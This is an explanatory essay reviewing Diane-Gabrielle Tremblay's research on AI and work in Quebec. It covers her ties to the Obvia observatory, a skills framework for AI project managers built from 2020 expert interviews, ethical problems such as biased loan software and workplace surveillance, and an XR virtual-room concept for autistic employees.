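# Diane-Gabrielle Tremblay's research on AI and employment in Quebec, and its links with Obvia

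## Who Tremblay is and how her work is connected to Obvia

Diane-Gabrielle Tremblay is a labour economist who teaches human resource management at Université TÉLUQ, the distance-learning university of the Université du Québec network. Since 2020 she has studied how artificial intelligence affects occupations, skills and the organization of work, mostly with Valéry Psyché, a professor of education at TÉLUQ, and the researcher Amina Yagoubi. They first interviewed AI specialists and used the interviews to list the skills that AI project managers need. By 2025 Tremblay was also working on AI and autistic employees.

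Tremblay is often mentioned with Obvia, Quebec's observatory on the societal impacts of AI, which has funded one of her projects. However, her earliest AI research appeared under the names of other institutions.

### From telework to AI

Tremblay has been at TÉLUQ since 1988, according to her profile in The Conversation, *Diane-Gabrielle Tremblay*. Her CV, *Diane Gabrielle Tremblay*, hosted by AGRH, a French-speaking association of human resource scholars, lists economics degrees from the Université du Québec à Montréal, a postgraduate diploma in the sociology of work from Paris VII and a doctorate in labour economics from Paris I. Her training in sociology is as relevant here as her training in economics, because her first AI studies are based on interviews with people in the field rather than employment statistics.

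Tremblay studied technology at work long before she studied AI. Her page in Université TÉLUQ's open repository, *Documents by diane-gabrielle.tremblay@teluq.ca*, lists a 2010 article with Laurent Taskin on managing teleworkers and another from the same year, with Émilie Genin, on self-employed IT workers. Other papers deal with working time at the end of a career. A long series covers Montreal's technology industries: aeronautics, IT firms, new media, and video games, where she and her co-authors compared the city with Los Angeles and Melbourne. She was already working with her later AI collaborators in this period, publishing with Psyché on knowledge sharing in 2012 and with Yagoubi on the careers of fashion designers in 2014.

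Telework remained central to her research. In November 2021, TÉLUQ gave her a research chair whose programme covered telework, coworking and hybrid work (Université TÉLUQ, *Lancement de la Chaire de recherche sur les enjeux socio-organisationnels*, 2021). The Royal Society of Canada elected her in September 2022, a first for the university according to Université TÉLUQ's *Prestigieuse reconnaissance pour la professeure Diane-Gabrielle Tremblay* (2022). AI remains a fairly small part of her output. Université TÉLUQ's *Publications, par année et par type* lists fifteen journal articles for 2023, of which two concern AI and the rest cover topics such as nurses, parents, caregivers and coworking.

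She also likes to do research with the organizations that will use it. AGRH lists projects with student associations, a federation of university professors, Quebec ministries and a committee on workers over 45. In 2018 she and Geneviève Demers wrote an article on whether researchers in such partnerships can theorize and act at the same time. The question also applies to the AI work, because a partner body co-published one of the main reports from that work.

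### An institutionalist view of employment

In July 2022 Tremblay published "Current issues in labour economics from an institutionalist approach" (translated title) in the journal *Interventions économiques*. Economists use the term "institutionalist" in a fairly definite sense.

Institutionalist economists, from the American John R. Commons in the early twentieth century onward, accept that costs affect employment but deny that costs alone determine it. Labour law, collective agreements, employers' rules on seniority and promotion, the training system, family policy and custom also affect who gets a job, what the job contains and who keeps it when the technology changes. Two hospitals that buy the same software can therefore end up with different jobs. In the simplest textbook account, by contrast, employment depends on prices and technology. An employer hires until one more hour of work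 brings in no more than it costs, and buys a machine if it can do the same work for less.

Much of Tremblay's earlier research fits this description. In 2016 she and Arnaud Scaillerez examined the European and North American legal frameworks for telework, and she also published on trade unions and work-life rights. A 2018 study with Marta Choroszewicz looked at how cultural and professional barriers can keep male lawyers in Helsinki and Montreal from using their legal right to parental leave.

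The approach is poor at forecasting. If the outcome depends on local rules, facts about the technology alone can't determine how many jobs will be lost. A harder objection is that when a machine becomes good enough and cheap enough, laws and agreements may only delay changes that costs would have brought about anyway. An institutionalist can answer that the delay matters a great deal to people who need time to retrain, and that the rules also affect which machines employers choose to buy in the first place. The strength of that answer depends on how quickly the technology improves.

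### One receptionist, four terms

The debate about AI and jobs conflates several things that an example can separate. An imaginary dental clinic has three receptionists, who each work 35 hours a week and divide their time in the same way.

| Task | Hours a week | Hours AI could do or alter | Hours the clinic hands to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and moving appointments | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Sending reminders | 4 | 4 | 4 |
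| Filing insurance claims | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Receiving patients and helping those who need it | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening, closing and tidying the clinic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 25 | 12 |

*Automation* means giving a machine a task that a person used to do. Here it covers 12 hours of each receptionist's week.

*Exposure* is the degree to which AI could perform or alter an occupation's tasks. Here it is 25 hours out of 35, or about 71%. Exposure measures what is possible, so the figure would be the same if the clinic had never bought any software. Published exposure figures are not forecasts of job loss, though readers can easily mistake them for that.

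With three receptionists, the software frees 36 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. The owner can dismiss one receptionist, and the other two will just about cover the remaining 69 hours of work. This is *job displacement*, the loss of a job because machines have taken over its tasks. Or the owner can keep all three and have them call patients who missed a visit, explain treatment costs and correct the software's booking errors. This is *job transformation*, a change in the tasks and skills of a job that continues to exist.

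The two can also happen together. If the owner dismisses one receptionist, the other two's jobs change, with more time at the desk and less on the phone. If one of the three retires and the owner doesn't replace them, the clinic loses a job without dismissing anyone, which makes this kind of displacement hard to see from inside a workplace.

The table doesn't determine which of these outcomes the clinic gets. An institutionalist looks first at factors such as whether a collective agreement forbids the dismissal, and whether the owner has been short of staff for years and would be glad of the spare hours, or simply wants the savings.

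### What Obvia is

Obvia (the Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'IA et du numérique) is a research network led by Université Laval that brings together 23 universities and colleges. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, finances it. According to Obvia's *Our mission*, the Fonds initiated the network in 2019 to encourage research across disciplines on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology, though the observatory's 2026 report gives 2018 as the founding year.

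In 2023 the Fonds renewed Obvia's mandate for five years with a $15 million grant. Nearly 200 member researchers and people from partner organizations met in January 2024 for the start of this second phase, according to Université Laval's *Une deuxième phase pour l'Obvia* (2024). A year later, Obvia had more than 250 members. Split evenly among 250 researchers, the grant comes to about $12,000 each per year, before running costs. So Obvia can supplement research funding and bring people together, but it doesn't employ its members, who stay at their own universities and do most of their work there. A paper by an Obvia member is therefore not automatically an Obvia paper, which matters when linking Tremblay's work to Obvia.

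Obvia divides its research into seven axes, including health, law and the arts. The one relevant to Tremblay's work is "Industry 4.0, work and employment". Industry 4.0 refers to production that relies on connected machines, sensors and data. Christian Lévesque of HEC Montréal and Julie Garneau of the Université du Québec en Outaouais, both specialists in labour relations and personnel management, have led this axis in recent years.

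A good example of its work is *Consultation sur la transformation des milieux de travail par le numérique*, a brief that Lévesque, Garneau and colleagues (2025) submitted to Quebec's labour ministry for its consultation on digital change in workplaces. The brief answers four questions about how AI affects labour relations and what lawmakers, employers and workers might do about it. It mostly synthesizes other people's research, so it contains little new evidence on Quebec. It reports that studies find mixed effects on the number of jobs, and that new jobs might eventually make up for lost ones, though many workers could still lose theirs.

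Lévesque and colleagues write far more about the quality of the jobs that remain. They argue that software that assigns tasks, sets the pace and monitors performance takes decisions away from workers and intensifies their work. They also expect workers to lose some skills as machines take over part of their expertise. But they add that AI with well-designed limits can give some people, especially professionals, more control over their time. In their reading of the literature, employers usually avoid unions by leaving workers' representatives out of AI projects altogether. This is easy to do because AI tends to be introduced gradually and out of sight.

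All of this is close to Tremblay's thinking. Lévesque and colleagues hold, much as an institutionalist would, that the effects of AI vary with its use (as a tool, a replacement or a means of surveillance), with the job, and with how the organization governs it. But this outlook is common among Quebec's labour researchers, so it doesn't show that she had any part in the brief.

### What ties Tremblay to Obvia

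The best evidence of Tremblay's connection to Obvia is its funding for her project "Development of Professional Skills: The Challenges of the Transition from Digital to Artificial ...". Obvia's *Six new research teams funded* lists her as principal researcher, with Psyché and Jocelyne Kiss of Université Laval as co-researchers. The team plans to study the use of AI in workplaces and to work with the people concerned to design responses to changing occupational roles and ethical problems, including training that takes account of diversity. The announcement describes these aims but no results. An international committee chose the six projects, which share nearly $900,000, but Obvia doesn't say how much each receives. The announcement is undated, but it came before the fall of 2025, when Obvia planned to open the next round.

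Obvia also counts her as a member. When TÉLUQ joined the network as an institutional partner, Obvia wrote that several of the university's researchers were already active members. It named Tremblay first and mentioned her grant. The grant programme's rules also suggest that she is a member. For an earlier round, Obvia's *Appel à projets innovants* required the principal researcher and at least two others to be members. If that rule still applied in Tremblay's round, all three people on her team had to be members.

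The third link is a paper on AI and autistic workers that Tremblay co-authored for Obvia's community science day in June 2025. Obvia has separately funded a project on the employability of autistic people, but its *New Program* names only Kiss as a researcher on that project. Tremblay, Psyché and Kiss published a 2025 article with sixteen other authors on workplace design by and for neurodivergent employees. Tremblay has therefore collaborated with Kiss, but that doesn't mean she holds Kiss's grant.

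Tremblay's older work doesn't appear to credit Obvia. Tremblay, Psyché and Yagoubi listed only TÉLUQ affiliations in their 2023 article on AI and an ethical society. Their report that year on the skills of AI project managers came from TÉLUQ and the Pôle en intelligence artificielle, a Montreal higher-education consortium. Obvia already existed when the team did its interviews in 2020, so timing alone doesn't explain the missing credit. The simplest explanation is that this was a TÉLUQ project with a different partner, and that Obvia began supporting Tremblay later.

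Tremblay is also not among the people who write for Obvia on employment. The 2025 brief has seven authors, and she isn't one of them. Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists Lévesque, Garneau and Charles Antoine Rioux as responsible for the work chapter. It lists Psyché as co-lead of the education axis, which gives her a more formal role in the observatory than Tremblay has. So it would be a mistake to quote Obvia's positions on jobs as Tremblay's, or the other way round.

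The two groups do have a link outside Obvia. Xavier Parent-Rocheleau of HEC Montréal, one of the brief's seven authors, co-edited a 2024 book on management in the digital age. Psyché and Tremblay wrote the book's chapter on how AI transforms organizations, occupations and skills.

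## The 2020 interviews with AI specialists and the skills framework they produced

In 2020 Tremblay, Psyché and Yagoubi set out to identify the skills needed to run an AI project in an organization. Their main result was a competency framework (in French, *référentiel de compétences*) for AI project managers, the people who run the development or introduction of AI systems. The framework is a structured list of what these managers must be able to do. Colleges and universities could use it to design courses, and employers could use it to hire and assess managers.

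The earliest related publication in Université TÉLUQ's repository is the three researchers' chapter in a 2022 Springer book, on the role of technology service providers in Montreal's emerging AI business ecosystem. A 129-page report with the full framework followed in 2023. *A Competency Framework for Training of AI Projects Managers* (Psyché, Tremblay and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter account in English. Two more articles use the same interviews. One is about how managers acquire their skills, and the other is about ethics and refers readers to the 2022 chapter for a description of Quebec's AI sector.

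Psyché and colleagues credit the Pôle en intelligence artificielle, not Obvia, in their framework article, although Obvia lists the article among its publications.

### Interviews and working groups

The ethics article, *La mise en œuvre de l'IA dans les organisations* (Tremblay, Psyché and Yagoubi, 2023), gives the fullest account of the interviews. From March to September 2020, the team interviewed 25 AI specialists for one to two hours each. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researcher had a list of topics but could follow the conversation elsewhere. The team wrote one interview guide for companies and another for public bodies and intermediary organizations.

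The researchers drew up a list of key figures in Quebec AI from their own contacts, word of mouth and, above all, connections visible on LinkedIn. They describe the sample as being as representative and diverse as possible, and it included entrepreneurs, consultants, suppliers, researchers and people from government. However, people whom their peers often cite as experts, and who are easy to find on LinkedIn, tend to know each other and to be doing well out of AI, so the sample probably missed people such as engineers who had left the field in disgust.

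The team also didn't set out to interview workers whose jobs AI was changing. That is reasonable for a list of management skills, but it is a weakness when the articles discuss AI's effects on employees. Employees know about effects that the firm selling the system may not, such as whether a new booking system has made a receptionist's day harder.

Interviews like these can still show that a problem exists and how it comes about. One participant had built a credit tool from a lender's past decisions, which had often gone against applicants with Muslim names. So at least one firm had this problem, but the interviews can't show how many others have it.

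Alongside the interviews, the team held three working groups on Zoom, on 29 April, 26 May and 10 June 2020, with about twenty experts in all. Each lasted three hours and began with talks by experts, followed by a discussion. The first was about the skills of an AI project manager. Accounts of the other two differ between the team's articles. According to the ethics article, one was on data governance and the other on cybersecurity and ethics. According to the framework article, the second group covered all three of those subjects and the third discussed AI for executives.

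This matters because Tremblay and colleagues write that ethical issues emerged over the months of research, but in every version, at least one session had ethics in its title. The team had therefore asked the experts to talk about ethics, though they may well have cared about it anyway.

The researchers recorded and transcribed every interview, then used NVivo, a text-analysis program, to group passages by theme and look for recurring ideas. For the ethics article, they arranged the results under five principles that the OECD had published in 2019.

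The ethics and framework articles both call the team's literature review systematic. In a systematic review, researchers report which databases they searched, what terms they used and how they decided which studies to keep, so that others can repeat the search. Neither article gives these details, so although the review is useful as background, readers can't tell whether the team missed studies with contrary findings.

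### Writing the framework with experts

The team turned all this into a list of skills using DACUM ("Developing A Curriculum"), a Canadian method from the 1960s. Usually a facilitator spends two days with people who do a job well, and together they list its tasks and what each task requires. The method is based on the idea that experienced practitioners can describe their work better than anyone else.

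Because of the pandemic, eleven experts met on Zoom for three consecutive half-days and put their ideas on virtual sticky notes. A college educational adviser who had used DACUM several times led the sessions.

On the first day, each expert spent 15 to 20 minutes alone writing a statement to complete the phrase "the individual must be able to". The statement had to begin with an action verb. The facilitators ruled out "know" and "understand", presumably because an employer can't observe either one directly. The published framework still uses both verbs in its skills for managers, which include "understand the algorithms" and "know the industry and the sector".

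On the second day, the group sorted the statements into families. On the third, they merged duplicates, separated general competencies from specific ones and ranked them from simple to complex. They based the ranking on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that runs from recognizing something to creating something new. The team also used the five project phases in the Project Management Institute (PMI) guide: initiation, planning, execution, control and closure.

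Afterwards the researchers used the interviews and older frameworks, including one by Quebec's professional order of administrators, to fill gaps. The committee of experts that had advised the project from the start then approved the final version. This is weaker validation than approval by a panel of outsiders, since people are likely to approve a list they helped to write.

It is also unclear whether the eleven experts were the practitioners that DACUM calls for. The team consulted technical, legal and human resources specialists as well as project managers, but didn't report in the framework article how many of the eleven had run an AI project themselves. Few people in Quebec can have run several by 2020. The team calls its approach "prospective", and the framework is partly a forecast of what the job would become.

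### What an AI project manager should be able to do

The published table has five domains, with 19 general competencies and 100 more detailed ones beneath them.

| Domain | General | Detailed | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leading the project | 5 | 19 | Carry out an impact study |
| B. Knowing the occupation and sector | 2 | 9 | Find processes where AI could add value |
| C. AI technology | 6 | 25 | Recognize a problem that AI can solve |
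| D. Governance | 4 | 18 | Identify the laws on personal data |
| E. Human and relational skills | 2 | 29 | Deal with ambiguity |
| Total | 19 | 100 | |

Domains A and E account for 48 of the 100 skills, and almost all of those would also apply to managing a project outside AI, such as building a bridge. Most of the AI-specific skills are in domains C and D.

The framework divides the broad aim of D2, "establish an AI project ethic", into five tasks for the manager: determine the key ethical elements, collect the team's concerns, propose solutions, spot ethical issues at every stage of the project, and set targets for the participation of diverse groups. The fourth task, D2.4, is further divided into specific competencies, including the ability to detect risks of sexist or racist discrimination (D2.4.1).

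For the credit tool, a manager could do this by, for example, comparing refusal rates between applicants with Muslim names and other applicants with similar finances before anyone used the tool on real customers. If the rates differed, the manager would have to find out why and propose a remedy (D2.3). D2.4.1 specifies what managers should look for, but not how to look or how large a difference is acceptable. Those are often the hard questions, so a course based on the framework would have to add a good deal of statistics and law.

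### From IT projects to AI projects

According to Tremblay and colleagues, the job of IT project manager has evolved into the more complex job of AI project manager. The imaginary dental clinic with three receptionists can illustrate this added complexity.

In an ordinary IT project, such as building appointment-booking software for the clinic, the manager finds out what rules the clinic follows, has programmers write them into the software and checks that the software applies them correctly. If two patients can book the same chair at the same time, the software has a fault, and someone fixes it.

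Now suppose that the clinic also wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Nobody can write down the rule, so the software has to learn one from past records. The manager's work changes at almost every step:

- Before anything else, the manager has to judge whether AI can solve the problem at all (C1.2 in the framework).
- The clinic's records become part of the product, so the manager must choose the sources and make sure the data are good (C2.2 and C4.2).
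- Some predictions will always be wrong. The manager has to read measures of performance (C4.1) and decide with the clinic how many errors it can live with.
- Patients' habits change, so the software may need further training after the clinic has begun to use it (C3.1).
- If patients from one neighbourhood have missed more visits in the past, the clinic might start double-booking everyone who lives there. The manager has to see this coming (D2.4).

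The budget, the deadlines and the impatient client remain, so this is job transformation. Tremblay and colleagues describe a similar change for software developers. Drawing on a 2020 industry report by David Ticoll, they write that a traditional programmer has to learn machine learning, statistics, how to handle unstructured data and several unfamiliar programming languages.

AI can also change how managers run projects of any kind. Psyché and colleagues base this point on other authors' work on systems that track a project's progress, simulate how long it will take, draw up the schedule and assign people to tasks. The manager then has to check that the system treats the team fairly. None of the participants quoted in the articles describes working this way.

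The team's evidence for the change as a whole is indirect. The team relied on what specialists said and on a comparison with four older frameworks for managers, human resources professionals and IT workers, none of which covered AI projects. It didn't follow IT project managers as they moved into AI, or compare them with AI project managers. The evidence supports the claim that the work has new requirements, but it doesn't show how many IT managers met them, or whether some lost the new jobs to people with a background in data science.

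The framework article also overstates its novelty. According to a footnote, risk management is the only one of its main competencies, apart from general human skills, that appears in another framework. But the other three items under planning, which are scope, costs and human resources, are all standard headings in the PMI guide that the team used.

### Learning the job from other people

Psyché, Tremblay and Payen Jean Baptiste (2024) returned to the interviews in *Les compétences à développer pour la gestion de projets en IA*, published in the journal *Médiations et médiatisations*. They asked how far managers can acquire these skills alone and how far they need other people.

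The article describes the AI project manager first as a manager of data. The participants talk more about collecting, cleaning, selecting and securing data than about algorithms. The manager is also responsible for ethics and security. In the researchers' view, people develop these abilities on the job. A beginner may trust whatever the system produces, and learns over time to catch its biases by talking with colleagues. Courses should therefore include teamwork and practical projects, and managers should work with people different enough from themselves to notice biases the managers would miss.

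This is plausible, and it fits the research on workplace learning that the article cites. The interviews add little support, though, because none of the quotations describes a manager learning from a colleague. The article also points out that most of the experts took part in groups, and takes their discussions as a sign of how people build skills at work. But the researchers set up those groups, so the discussions are little evidence of what happens in a company.

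Every quotation with a code in the ethics article and the 2024 article comes from one of the same six sources, five companies and one organization. Nearly all of these quotations come from three of the companies. The coding may have drawn on all 25 interviews, but the articles include very little of what the other participants thought.

The quotations also change slightly between the two articles. In the ethics article, one company lists four levels of complexity in AI work, from collecting data to having a solid IT system. In the 2024 article, part of that list comes from a different company. The quotations are therefore better read as illustrations than as an exact record.

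Both articles repeat without comment one company's claim that AI can read the entire Internet in two hours, while a human would need 25 years. The claim needed a challenge, since no human could read the Internet even in 25 lifetimes. The mistake does not affect the framework, but it is a reminder that some of the experts were selling AI.

### After ChatGPT

The interviews ended more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2024 article mentions ChatGPT and its competitors as context, but its evidence is from 2020. The participants mostly talked about AI as something a firm builds by training a model on data, and one said that a company's competitive advantage lies in its data, not its algorithm.

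Many organizations now buy access to a model that another company has trained. Their project managers can't clean the training data and may never find out what the data contained, so parts of domain C apply to them less directly. They still have to judge whether AI suits the problem, check its output and protect personal information.

Psyché and colleagues expected technical skills to become outdated sooner than communication, team management and attention to diversity, the least AI-specific skills in the framework. They cite a World Economic Forum estimate that professional skills have an average half-life of five years, and they recommend short courses that institutions can update often. If that estimate is right, about half of the skills in the 2020 framework had lost their value by 2025.

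Later sources suggest that the broad outline has held up. In guidance from May 2025, PMI (2025) says AI project managers don't need to build models but do need to understand the steps from defining a problem, through data preparation and training, to monitoring in use. This agreement is weaker evidence because the team had built its framework on PMI's own guide. PMI also offers a certification in managing AI, so it has a reason to present the job as distinct.

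A master's thesis by Houansou (2025) is a better check because it is based on a survey of project management professionals instead of AI specialists. Houansou stresses adaptability, an understanding of new technologies and the ability to handle ethical implications, all of which are in the framework. But Houansou asked respondents how they think AI will transform the job, so the survey can't show whether managers with these skills run better projects.

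TÉLUQ has designed courses that draw on the framework, so researchers could run a more direct test by comparing AI projects run by people who took the courses with similar projects run by people who didn't. They could check which projects stayed within budget, remained in use and avoided the kind of bias that the credit tool's developer had to correct.

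## Surveillance, well-being and the inclusion of autistic workers

Managers who follow the skills framework have to look for ethical problems throughout a project. In their 2023 ethics article in the journal *Ad Machina*, Tremblay and colleagues describe such problems, including loan software that reproduces old prejudices and employers who watch their staff too closely. By 2025 Tremblay had also joined a project on AI tools for autistic employees, whom the ethics article doesn't mention.

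### What the loan software learned

The ethics article includes an interview with a participant whose credit tool drew on a lender's past refusals of people with Muslim names. According to the participant, the company seemed quite comfortable with those refusals.

Software of this kind finds patterns in past decisions. Suppose a lender's staff approved 60% of applicants with Muslim names and 80% of other applicants, although the two groups had similar incomes and debts. A model that copied these decisions well would reproduce the gap. It would also do well on a simple accuracy test that compared its answers with the same decisions, so nobody would notice the problem without looking for it.

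Tremblay and colleagues think AI could reduce prejudice here if the model ignored whether a name is Muslim. That may not be enough, since an address or a country of birth can reveal much the same thing. They warn that other biases may appear after developers correct the first. The participant's example is a 105-year-old who applies for a loan when every borrower in the data was between 18 and 89. The model has no similar cases, so its answers can become unstable. Cleaning the data won't fix this, and the lender needs more data or a rule that sends unusual applications to a person.

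Even a fair decision can be hard to explain. A neural network makes so many small calculations that its own developers may struggle to explain a particular result, which is why people call it a "black box". This matters to applicants who want to know why they were refused. But the participant who uses the term in the article doesn't seem worried, and calls the technology "perfect" because it pushes back the limits of what was possible. The loan participant supports the researchers' point better, saying that people expect AI to be 100% accurate, that it isn't, and that its errors are difficult to justify.

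Tremblay and colleagues add that semantic analysis, which they call a "white box", was regaining support in debates about AI, partly for ethical reasons. In practice, neural networks became dominant, and ChatGPT and its competitors all use them.

The interviews provide less evidence about responsibility. The main quotation is from a supplier whose contracts give clients ownership of their data but let the supplier use aggregated, anonymized data to study industry trends. This doesn't address who is to blame when an automated system makes a mistake. Tremblay and colleagues take that question from other authors and don't answer it. In the loan case, those who might be to blame include the staff who made the old decisions, the developer who trained a model on them and the lender who didn't object.

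They also write that their experts identified several kinds of high-risk AI, but the list they print cites a page about the European Commission's proposed rules. The list covers critical infrastructure, education, policing and the courts, and leaves out hiring and the management of workers. The omission is strange in an article about AI in organizations, especially as an earlier passage gives employment as an example of a high-risk area.

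### Three dangers for employees

Tremblay and colleagues base their account of the dangers to employees on a 2021 article by Abid in *Gestion*, a management magazine published by HEC Montréal. They adopt Abid's three "traps" and give a remedy for each.

| Danger | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Biased systems reject good candidates from minorities, and people come to see the organization as unfair | Representative data, designers who know about bias, more diverse design teams |
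| Punishment | Employers use performance data to watch and discipline staff, which causes stress and unhealthy competition | Use AI to improve work in general, for example by developing skills and team cohesion |
| Intrusion | Systems that rate employees' expertise or motivation search their private lives, including their social media | Managers who can detect sexist or racist discrimination |

The remedies for exclusion are sensible, if familiar. The remedy for punishment depends heavily on the employer's good intentions, because the same data can be used to help workers or to punish them. In the imaginary dental clinic, software might record how long each receptionist spends on a call. The owner could use the records to see who needs help with the booking system, and a year later to decide whom to dismiss. The records could also be misleading, because a receptionist who spends ten minutes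 calming a frightened patient would look slow.

To address intrusion, Tremblay and colleagues recommend a skill, D2.4.1 in the framework, that covers only sexist and racist discrimination. This doesn't fit the problem, because a system that reads every employee's social media equally thoroughly may not discriminate against anyone and is still intrusive. They also mention software that could supposedly guess a person's sexual orientation from a photo. It is doubtful that software can do this, though a wrong guess could also do plenty of harm. A manager who applied the skill literally would miss this example. A limit on what employers may collect would address the danger more directly.

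In their conclusion, the researchers say that all three dangers emerge clearly from the interviews, but the printed quotations support only exclusion. The victims in that case are borrowers, whereas Abid is concerned about job candidates. Another participant remarks that a dishonest developer could teach an algorithm that everyone on Earth is white, which is about exclusion in a broad sense. No quotation concerns the surveillance of employees, and those on privacy are about customers. The loan participant, for example, wonders whether a firm may use all its client data to make predictions. The full transcripts may contain more, though the team didn't set out to interview the employees whom such systems would monitor.

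The article takes most of its evidence on surveillance from a 2021 paper by Côté and Su in the same journal. They describe applications that guide employees through their tasks and record how long each activity takes and how long the employee is idle. This monitoring can be a serious source of stress, and the ethical problem is worse when employers don't explain why they are doing it. In its 2025 brief to the labour ministry, Obvia raises similar concerns, also based on other people's research. There are good reasons to worry about surveillance, but Tremblay's interviews add little evidence for them.

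### Enforced rules and ethics training

Tremblay and colleagues mainly recommend mandatory rules on AI that organizations follow in practice, and ethics training for both managers and technical staff.

They argue bluntly that voluntary principles aren't enough, because large companies exist to make profits and can talk about ethics to look good. Yet they don't name a body that should enforce the rules or suggest a penalty for breaking them, and they soon return to the skills that managers should acquire. The six steps for reducing bias that they borrow from Manyika and colleagues are also voluntary, and include keeping up with research, discussing human biases on the basis of facts, and investing in a more diverse AI workforce.

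The loan example suggests that enforcement matters more than training. The participant had seen the bias, and a course might have helped others see it. But the company seemed comfortable refusing people because of their names, and a well-trained project manager can't do much about that without a law or a superior to appeal to. Training is more useful where managers don't know about a problem. Another participant says AI moves too fast for the people who should be analyzing its ethical issues to keep up, and a course won't give them more time.

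The recommendations leave out unions, which is surprising given Tremblay's earlier work on them. Under the framework, managers collect the ethical concerns of the project team, but the people whose work the system will monitor are often outside that team. A union or other employee representatives could negotiate what the employer records and who sees it. The rules would also be easier to enforce, since the people they protect would be there to notice a breach.

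### A virtual room for autistic employees

Psyché, Payen Jean Baptiste and Tremblay wrote a 2024 chapter on digital well-being and AI at work. It is harder to find than the team's articles because it is missing from Tremblay's list in Université TÉLUQ's open repository and from the publications on Psyché's TÉLUQ page.

Tremblay's co-authors in the 2025 work on autistic employees include Jocelyne Kiss, a professor of design at Université Laval, and specialists in rehabilitation, philosophy and education. At the May 2025 congress of Acfas, a French-language scientific association, Reyes, Michaud and colleagues (2025) said that autistic people may have the skills for a job and still have trouble getting into the labour market.

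*AI & XR Explorations to Support Social Interactions* (Michaud, Reyes-Consuelo and Proulx-Guimond, with Tremblay, Kiss and fourteen others, 2025) states that most autistic people in North America are unemployed, and that workplace adaptations haven't changed the figures, even when autistic people find them helpful. For the unemployment claim, it cites a study of the lived experience of unemployed and underemployed autistic adults, which isn't an obvious source for a statistic about all of North America.

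They argue that social contact at work causes many autistic people discomfort and can lead to severe burnout. Impromptu conversations are particularly difficult, and the room can also be a problem. The same person may react differently to the same situation on different days, so the researchers doubt that a fixed list of accommodations can work. They want a system that detects discomfort and adapts in real time.

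To explore the idea, the team used speculative design, a method in which designers invent a product, present it as if it existed and ask people to discuss it. The discussion can reveal objections before anyone spends money to build it. The team began by asking what would happen if an autistic person could enter a personal virtual space at any time.

They then made a video about a young autistic man in a meeting with his co-workers. He already has the usual adaptations but is still uncomfortable. With an extended reality (XR) device, such as a virtual or augmented reality headset, he could shut out some or all of the room without leaving it. AI would summarize the meeting and pick out what he needs to remember. He could take part from inside a virtual space, which he could decorate with things that interest him.

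The full proposal adds to the video sensors that would measure the user's stress and mental load and adjust the virtual surroundings. The user could choose whom to talk to and practise social situations in advance. A human supporter would join remotely for conversations about the user's interests.

Part of their justification is psychoanalytic. Drawing on Jacques Lacan and others, they suggest that autistic people may have an altered sense of self, and that a personal space could substitute for a missing psychological boundary. They concede that psychoanalysis doesn't establish a cause and that the origins of autistic experience remain unknown, but a few lines later they treat the missing boundary as a fact about autism. The device doesn't depend on this theory, because someone who finds a noisy meeting exhausting might want a quiet virtual room whatever the cause.

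### What the participants thought

Six neurodivergent people and ten experts in fields related to autism discussed the video. "Neurodivergent" is a broad term for people whose ways of thinking or perceiving differ from the norm. The article doesn't specify how many of the six were autistic or had jobs. Six out of sixteen is a low share for a project that describes its design as "by and for" neurodivergent employees.

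The discussion still produced some good objections. One participant doubted the device would make a person feel isolated from the meeting, but thought everyone in the room would need time to get used to it so that the wearer wasn't stigmatized. Another pointed out that a headset can't block smells, physical contact or every sound, and preferred not to attend in person and to have an intelligent agent interact with the meeting. This seems a strong alternative. The researchers themselves cite evidence that remote exchanges can be easier for autistic people, and telework, which Tremblay has studied for decades, is cheaper than equipping a room with sensors. The video deals with jobs where the employee has to be present, but an employer could first ask whether that is necessary.

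Others wanted a game in which autistic people could practise unexpected conversations and their colleagues could learn about the difficulties. One version was an escape game that players could finish only with the autistic person's help. This game would require co-workers to adapt too, whereas the virtual room leaves the meeting mostly unchanged.

Michaud and colleagues call their preliminary results promising and cite supportive testimonials from autistic people. But they report no workplace trial of the virtual room, and nobody measured whether it helped a person find a job, keep one or get through a meeting with less stress. The speculative method can't establish this and wasn't meant to produce a consensus. The journal also accepted the article three days after receiving it, which left little time for peer review.

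The wider project had earlier prototypes. Psyché's TÉLUQ page lists a 2023 article on virtual reality for autistic employees, with preliminary results on well-being from physiological measurements. Tremblay was not an author. Obvia's *Promoting employability for autistic individuals* describes a system that represents social interactions in real time and showed "potential" in initial results. The team's next steps include sharing what it has learned and assessing the system's social impacts.

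Tremblay's contribution is hard to isolate. She is seventh of 19 authors on the article, eighth of ten on the Acfas talk and fifth of 18 on the June talk at Obvia, and the article doesn't specify who did what. Unlike the 2023 ethics article, it lists Obvia among her affiliations. Michaud and colleagues thank Obvia and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada, the federal funder, without giving amounts. In *Compagnon virtuel XR-IA*, the slides for the June talk, Reyes, Michaud and Proulx-Guimond thank both again, along with the Fonds de recherche du Québec. The partners include two autism associations and OVA.IA, a company that makes software for building virtual environments.

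The proposal also raises the dangers that Tremblay and colleagues described in 2023. Stress readings are more intimate than a record of idle time, and a system could misread them, since a racing heart can come from distress, excitement or climbing stairs. The purpose is different here, because the readings are meant to help the person wearing the device, and the title of the Acfas talk refers to workers monitoring their own well-being. But an employer with access to the readings could use them to judge who copes badly with meetings. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that data sharing raises ethical issues but say they don't have room to discuss them. Before a workplace trial, they would have to decide who can see the readings and whether employees can switch off the sensors without losing access to the quiet room.

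## Jobs lost or tasks changed: Tremblay's conclusion and later evidence

Tremblay expects AI to eliminate some jobs and change many others. In their 2023 ethics article, Tremblay and colleagues write that occupations with a lot of repetitive work are at greater risk, and that some sectors are more likely than others to lose jobs. In other occupations, people will pass the simplest tasks to AI and keep the analysis and decisions, so their jobs will change but continue. New jobs will also appear, such as those for consultants and salespeople who link technical teams with the rest of a company.

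This position takes up about a page of the article and draws on other publications. The team interviewed 25 specialists but didn't count jobs before and after AI at any employer. For the general claim that automation will change jobs and replace tasks, Tremblay and colleagues cite a 2017 report by the consulting firm McKinsey. They take the new occupations from Ticoll's 2020 industry report and the sectors at risk from a Statistics Canada study, *Automation and Job Transformation in Canada* by Frenette and Frank (2020). They give no source for the claim that people will still do the analysis and make the decisions.

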